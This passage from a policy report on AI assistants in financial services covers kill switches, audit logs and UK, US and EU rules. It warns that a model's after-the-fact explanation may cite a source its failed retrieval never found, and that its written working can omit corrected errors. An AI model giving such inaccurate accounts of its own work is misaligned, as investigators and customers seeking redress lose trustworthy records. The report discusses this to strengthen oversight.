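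Someone must also be able to suspend the service without waiting for a committee. Suppose the lender learns on a Friday evening that a model update made the assistant treat one loan as flat-interest. The person on duty should be able to switch off payment quotes for that loan, or all standing orders, while leaving the rest of the service running. Staff should then preserve the logs, find every customer who received a quote after the update, correct any standing orders and compensate anyone who lost money. The firm should not restore what it switched off until the assistant passes tests that the faulty version would have failed. The firm also needs a fallback, such as the previous model or a phone line with enough staff.

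### What the log must hold

Finding those customers is possible only if the firm has kept the right records. To reconstruct an answer, it needs:

- the question, the earlier conversation and the time of each message
- the facts about the customer that the system used, and the source of each
- the versions of the model, its instructions, its settings and the surrounding software
- the passages and records that the system retrieved, with the dates they applied
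- each calculation, with its formula, inputs and result
- every draft, and the verdict, threshold and version of each check, including any check that did not run
- what the reviewer saw, what she decided and when
- the exact text the customer received, or the action taken and her permission for it

The log has to store the text itself, because running the question again may produce a different answer and the supplier may have retired the model. For an assistant that acts on accounts, the record of permission matters most in a dispute. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA's board commissioned, lists traceable authority, actions and outcomes among the foundations of finance run by AI agents, partly because customers need them to obtain redress.

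Such a log is a risk because it collects people's salaries, debts and family circumstances in one place. The firm should restrict who can read it, record who reads it, and delete it once the law and the time limits for complaints allow. Nobody who runs the assistant should be able to edit the log.

A model's explanation of its own answer can't replace these records. If an investigator asks why it quoted £216.67, the model predicts a plausible explanation, just as it predicted the answer. The explanation might cite the product record as the source of the interest convention, even though the log shows that the search for that record failed. The working a model writes before answering is better evidence because it is produced at the time, but it can leave out errors that the model corrected, as happened in the tests with planted false sums. A firm can keep the working as a clue, but should rely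 on the retrieved record, the calculation and the checks to establish what happened.

### Which requirements are binding?

The two UK regimes that matter most for a consumer-facing assistant are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable for their areas. Both are binding whether the firm built its AI or bought it, but neither sets a maximum error rate or names the checks a firm must use.

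The Mills Review, published on 6 July 2026, made seven recommendations to the FCA's board. It concluded that the overall framework remains sound, but that showing good outcomes will become harder as systems act more independently. For example, after a customer consents once, an agent might make thousands of small decisions and harm her before she notices.

The FCA responded on 19 October with a speech by its chief data, information and intelligence officer, Jessica Rusu, and *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the collection contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements. The good examples include testing outcomes for different kinds of customer, monitoring live results and defining in advance what triggers an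 escalation. The poor examples include firms that added governance only after deployment and then found gaps in accountability. According to Mondaq, the FCA also warned firms not to rely too heavily on a human in the loop. If people keep having to intervene, the firm should consider changing the model or the way it is used.

Firms don't have to follow examples like these, but a supervisor may well ask why a firm ignored them. According to Mondaq, their publication is a strong sign that AI is becoming a higher priority for the FCA.

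FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, has a binding rule (Rule 3110) that requires each firm to maintain a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. In non-binding guidance from June 2024 (Regulatory Notice 24-09), FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. US guidance on model risk for banks is also non-binding, and regulators revise it, so a bank needs to confirm that the current version covers language models.

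The EU has gone furthest towards AI-specific law. Its AI Act classes two common financial uses as high-risk: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. A chatbot that only explains savings accounts is in neither class. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the people overseeing them must be able to understand, override and stop them. Firms that use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for both financial uses.

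| Document | Status | What it means for checks |
|---|---|---|
| UK Consumer Duty and Senior Managers Regime | Binding | The firm and named managers answer for outcomes |
| FCA good and poor practice, October 2026 | Guidance by example | Test by customer group, monitor and define escalation |
| Mills Review, July 2026 | Recommendations to the FCA | Prepare for traceable agents and changes to the rules |
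| FCA framework for AI agents | Planned | Standards for identity, authority and accountability |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding on US brokers | Supervise AI-assisted business like any other |
| FINRA Regulatory Notice 24-09, June 2024 | Guidance | Apply existing rules to generative AI |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, applying from December 2027 | Keep logs and give people real power to intervene |

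### Chatbots outside financial regulation

Suppose a customer's bank assistant and a general chatbot give her the same bad answer about her pension. The bank is accountable for that answer under the Consumer Duty, but the chatbot's maker probably isn't, even if both products run on the same model.

The difference comes from the regulatory perimeter, the boundary around activities that need the FCA's authorisation. Mills explains that a firm falls inside it when it carries on a specified activity, for a specified kind of product, by way of business. Regulated advice means a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. The FCA's published position is that users of general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. Gareth Fatchett, a solicitor, disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026). He accepts that there are legal complications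 but argues that the regulator's conclusion deserves serious scrutiny.

Many customers don't know about the boundary between regulated and unregulated advice. Mills reports that about 26% of UK adults trust general tools for financial advice. COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice* reports Rusu's figure that only 40% of those who use AI for advice realise they have no recourse if it goes wrong. Consumer law may help some of them, though Mills cites a Law Commission paper which found that the law's effectiveness depends on the context.

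For now the FCA is asking AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". According to Mondaq, the FCA has not made clear whether this is voluntary or might become a rule. A customer could usefully learn from a disclaimer that she would have no claim against the provider, but it would not correct a wrong pension deadline. People who see the same warning under every answer may also stop reading it.

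A chatbot that starts taking actions, rather than only answering questions, may come under FCA regulation. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that payment services, credit broking and financial advice are among the activities that may need authorisation, and that calling a business a technology provider doesn't exempt it. The FCA says it will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary.

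### Are the existing rules enough?

The main argument for keeping the existing rules is that they apply to outcomes, so they don't depend on the technology. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026. A rule written in 2023 that required every assistant to review its own answers would have made some answers worse. Under the Consumer Duty, a firm can drop a check when a better one appears, but it remains responsible for the result.

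Firms mostly support this approach. Those that responded to Mills asked for clarity about how the rules apply, and none wanted to change the accountability of senior managers. Some members of an industry body want non-binding examples, according to TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*. Firms have an interest in avoiding new duties, so their support is weaker evidence for the approach than support from consumer groups would be.

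The drawback of flexible rules is that if nobody defines sufficient evidence, one bank can launch after 3,000 independently marked cases and another after a demonstration to its board, and both can call their testing proportionate. The gaps in documentation that the FCA found suggest that some firms need more than general principles. Requiring firms to report near misses and keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct what happened would address this without writing any particular check into law, and the FCA may be able to achieve most of this with its existing powers.

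Those powers are less useful for two other problems. The first is that many firms may depend on the same model, so one faulty update could produce the same wrong answer at several banks, and no bank could see the pattern from its own logs. Mills therefore recommends monitoring the whole system as well as each firm. The second is that some tools fall outside regulation. Better guidance for banks doesn't protect people who take advice from a general chatbot, and it could even lead more people to do so. UKCFA's *AI and retail investment* argues that if the regulated route is harder to use, investors will turn to unregulated tools that are quicker and sound more confident. That argument supports lighter rules for banks as much as new rules for chatbots.

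The case for new law is therefore strongest for general chatbots, but the FCA is not asking for it. *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reports that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, ruled out advocating legislative change. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, was more open. According to Legal 500, he said in evidence to MPs on 13 October that the perimeter may eventually have to shift, and that this was a question for society and Parliament. Parliament would find the new line hard to draw. A chatbot that remembers a user's salary, debts and children from earlier conversations can turn a general question about pensions into something very close to personal advice, even if the user never asks for a recommendation.
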